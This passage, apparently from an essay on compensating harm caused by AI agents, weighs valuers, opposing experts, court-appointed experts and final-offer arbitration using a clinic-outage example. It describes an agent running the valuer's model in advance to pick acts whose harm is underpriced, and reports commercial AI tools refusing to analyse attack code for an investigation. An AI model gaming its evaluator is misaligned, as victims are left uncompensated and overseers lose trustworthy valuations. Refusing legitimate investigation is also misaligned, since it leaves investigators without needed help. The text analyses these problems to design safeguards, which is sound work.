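An agent that looks for underpriced acts also benefits from using the same model as the valuer. If it can run that model on each possible act beforehand, it can predict nearly all of the valuer's errors, and its expected underpayment when choosing among a hundred acts approaches the full $25,100. The valuer could make its errors harder to predict by choosing a model at random after the act and keeping its instructions private.

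The valuer could ask a fresh copy of the agent's own model which files to inspect, and leave the valuation to people or a different model. The SEAM experiments found that a fresh copy reading the same records can identify a danger that the agent passed over in the middle of its task.

The company that sells a model can also decide what an investigator may do with it. Jacobs reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, commercial AI tools would not process the code because they could not distinguish an investigation from an intrusion. Hugging Face instead reviewed more than 17,000 actions with GLM 5.2, an open model that it ran on its own machines. METR met similar blocks until OpenAI lifted them. A valuer that needs the operator's permission to use its tools is less independent, so it seems wise to keep an open model ready.

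### When opponents reveal the truth

Courts have traditionally tolerated partisan experts in the belief that each side will expose the other's omissions. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, worked out when this belief is right. In their model, the parties can withhold evidence but can't forge it. Suppose both know the true loss L, and the judge has seen some of the evidence and is about to award a different sum. If the award is too low, the victim gains by showing the rest, and if it is too high, the operator does. Neither side has a reason to correct the award only when it equals L.

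In this argument, the judge needs very little skill when there are two informed opponents, because the judge can take whatever evidence they produce at face value. If only one party is informed, the judge has to know what evidence might exist and assume the worst when some of it is missing.

But the opponent who would gain from revealing the fact has to know it. If the clinic hasn't discovered that its records are corrupted, it doesn't know that it should object to an award of $20,000, and the operator is content with that amount. The judge hears two experts argue over whether lost bookings cost $17,600 or $23,000, and may reasonably conclude that the true figure is somewhere in between.

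The argument also fails when both opponents want to keep the same secret. If the agent leaked patients' files, the clinic may be as anxious as the operator to hide the leak, since it would lose patients if the leak became known. The two could then settle the outage privately, leaving the patients uncompensated.

An uninformed victim can search for hidden losses. If a full check of the clinic's files costs $15,000 and would reveal $160,000 of hidden loss if records were corrupted, the clinic gains on average from checking only if it thinks the chance of corruption is above 9.4%. In the running example the chance is 50%, so a clinic that knew the odds would check. If only one outage in 50 corrupted records, the expected gain would be $3,200 before the cost of the check. A sensible clinic wouldn't pay for it, and the one victim in 50 whose records were corrupted would go almost entirely uncompensated.

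Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, give a reason to pay someone to search for evidence for only one side. Suppose a neutral investigator is rewarded only when the evidence changes the decision. If she finds strong evidence for both sides, it cancels out and she earns nothing, so after finding evidence for one side she has little reason to look for evidence for the other. Two advocates, each rewarded for advancing one side's case, don't face this problem. A regulator could apply this by paying a victims' investigator a share of any hidden loss she proves. The operator would be charged for this share on top of the victim's compensation. The investigator could spread her costs over many outages, including those a single clinic would not bother to investigate. She would also have a motive to exaggerate, but the operator could use its logs to rebut inflated claims.

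### Experts appointed by the court

A judge who distrusts both sides' experts can appoint another under Rule 706 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, and both sides can question that expert. In most civil cases the parties pay the expert, in proportions the judge decides. In a survey of federal judges that Cecil and Willging published in 1993, only about a fifth had ever appointed such an expert, and many saw doing so as a step for exceptional cases.

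For damage by an AI agent, the main attraction of a court-appointed expert is that the court could adopt the protections that the experiments support. It could draw the expert at random from a list, fix the fee in advance, and keep the agent's estimate and both sides' claims sealed until the expert had recorded a figure. It could also order the operator to produce its full logs and the clinic to open its files. The expert could then find something that neither side had mentioned, which the opposed experts in the clinic's case cannot do.

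A court-appointed expert will find the full harm only if the order covers the right records and the fee pays for a proper search. An expert instructed to value four days of lost bookings will value only those. The fee could consume most of a small award if the clinic had to pay it, so the operator should normally pay it through the court. Judges may also defer too readily to an expert they chose themselves. Two partisan experts at least show the judge that the figure is disputed. A single neutral expert's mistake may go unchallenged, particularly if the clinic can't afford to hire someone to question it.

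### Final-offer arbitration

Final-offer arbitration is another way to discourage exaggeration. Each side submits one figure and the arbitrator must choose one of the two, so a side that exaggerates risks having the other side's figure chosen. In ordinary arbitration, each side has a reason to name an extreme figure if the arbitrator tends to split the difference. Major League Baseball has used final-offer arbitration for players' salaries since the 1970s.

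Brams and Merrill calculated in 1983 how far apart the offers should be. Suppose the arbitrator privately forms a view of the fair sum and picks whichever offer is closer. Neither side knows that view, but both know its probability distribution, with median m and density f. A side that makes its offer more extreme gains if it wins but is less likely to win. When these effects balance for both sides, the offers lie at equal distances from m, and

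higher offer − lower offer = 1/f(m).

For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, this gap is about 2.5σ. If the arbitrator's view of the clinic's outage centres on $20,000 with a σ of $4,000, the operator should offer about $15,000 and the clinic should ask for about $25,000.

The best offer depends on what the arbitrator is likely to believe, not on the true loss. An operator that knows of $160,000 in hidden damage still does best to offer $15,000, because the arbitrator hasn't seen the damage and will regard the offer as reasonable. Baseball suits the method because both sides can look up how well the player has performed.

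Final-offer arbitration fits poorly with the no-one-worse-off constraint even when nothing is hidden. If the clinic really lost $20,000, it has an even chance of receiving $15,000, which would leave it $5,000 short. An arbitrator free to award the sum she thought fair would typically be off by $4,000 or less. Final offers may still work better than splitting the difference between two absurd claims, and the risk of losing encourages the parties to settle first.

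That risk affects the weaker side more. Farber showed in 1980 that the party more afraid of losing makes the more moderate offer, which wins more often but for less money. A small clinic facing a large operator would probably ask for less than $25,000, and its average award would be less than its loss.
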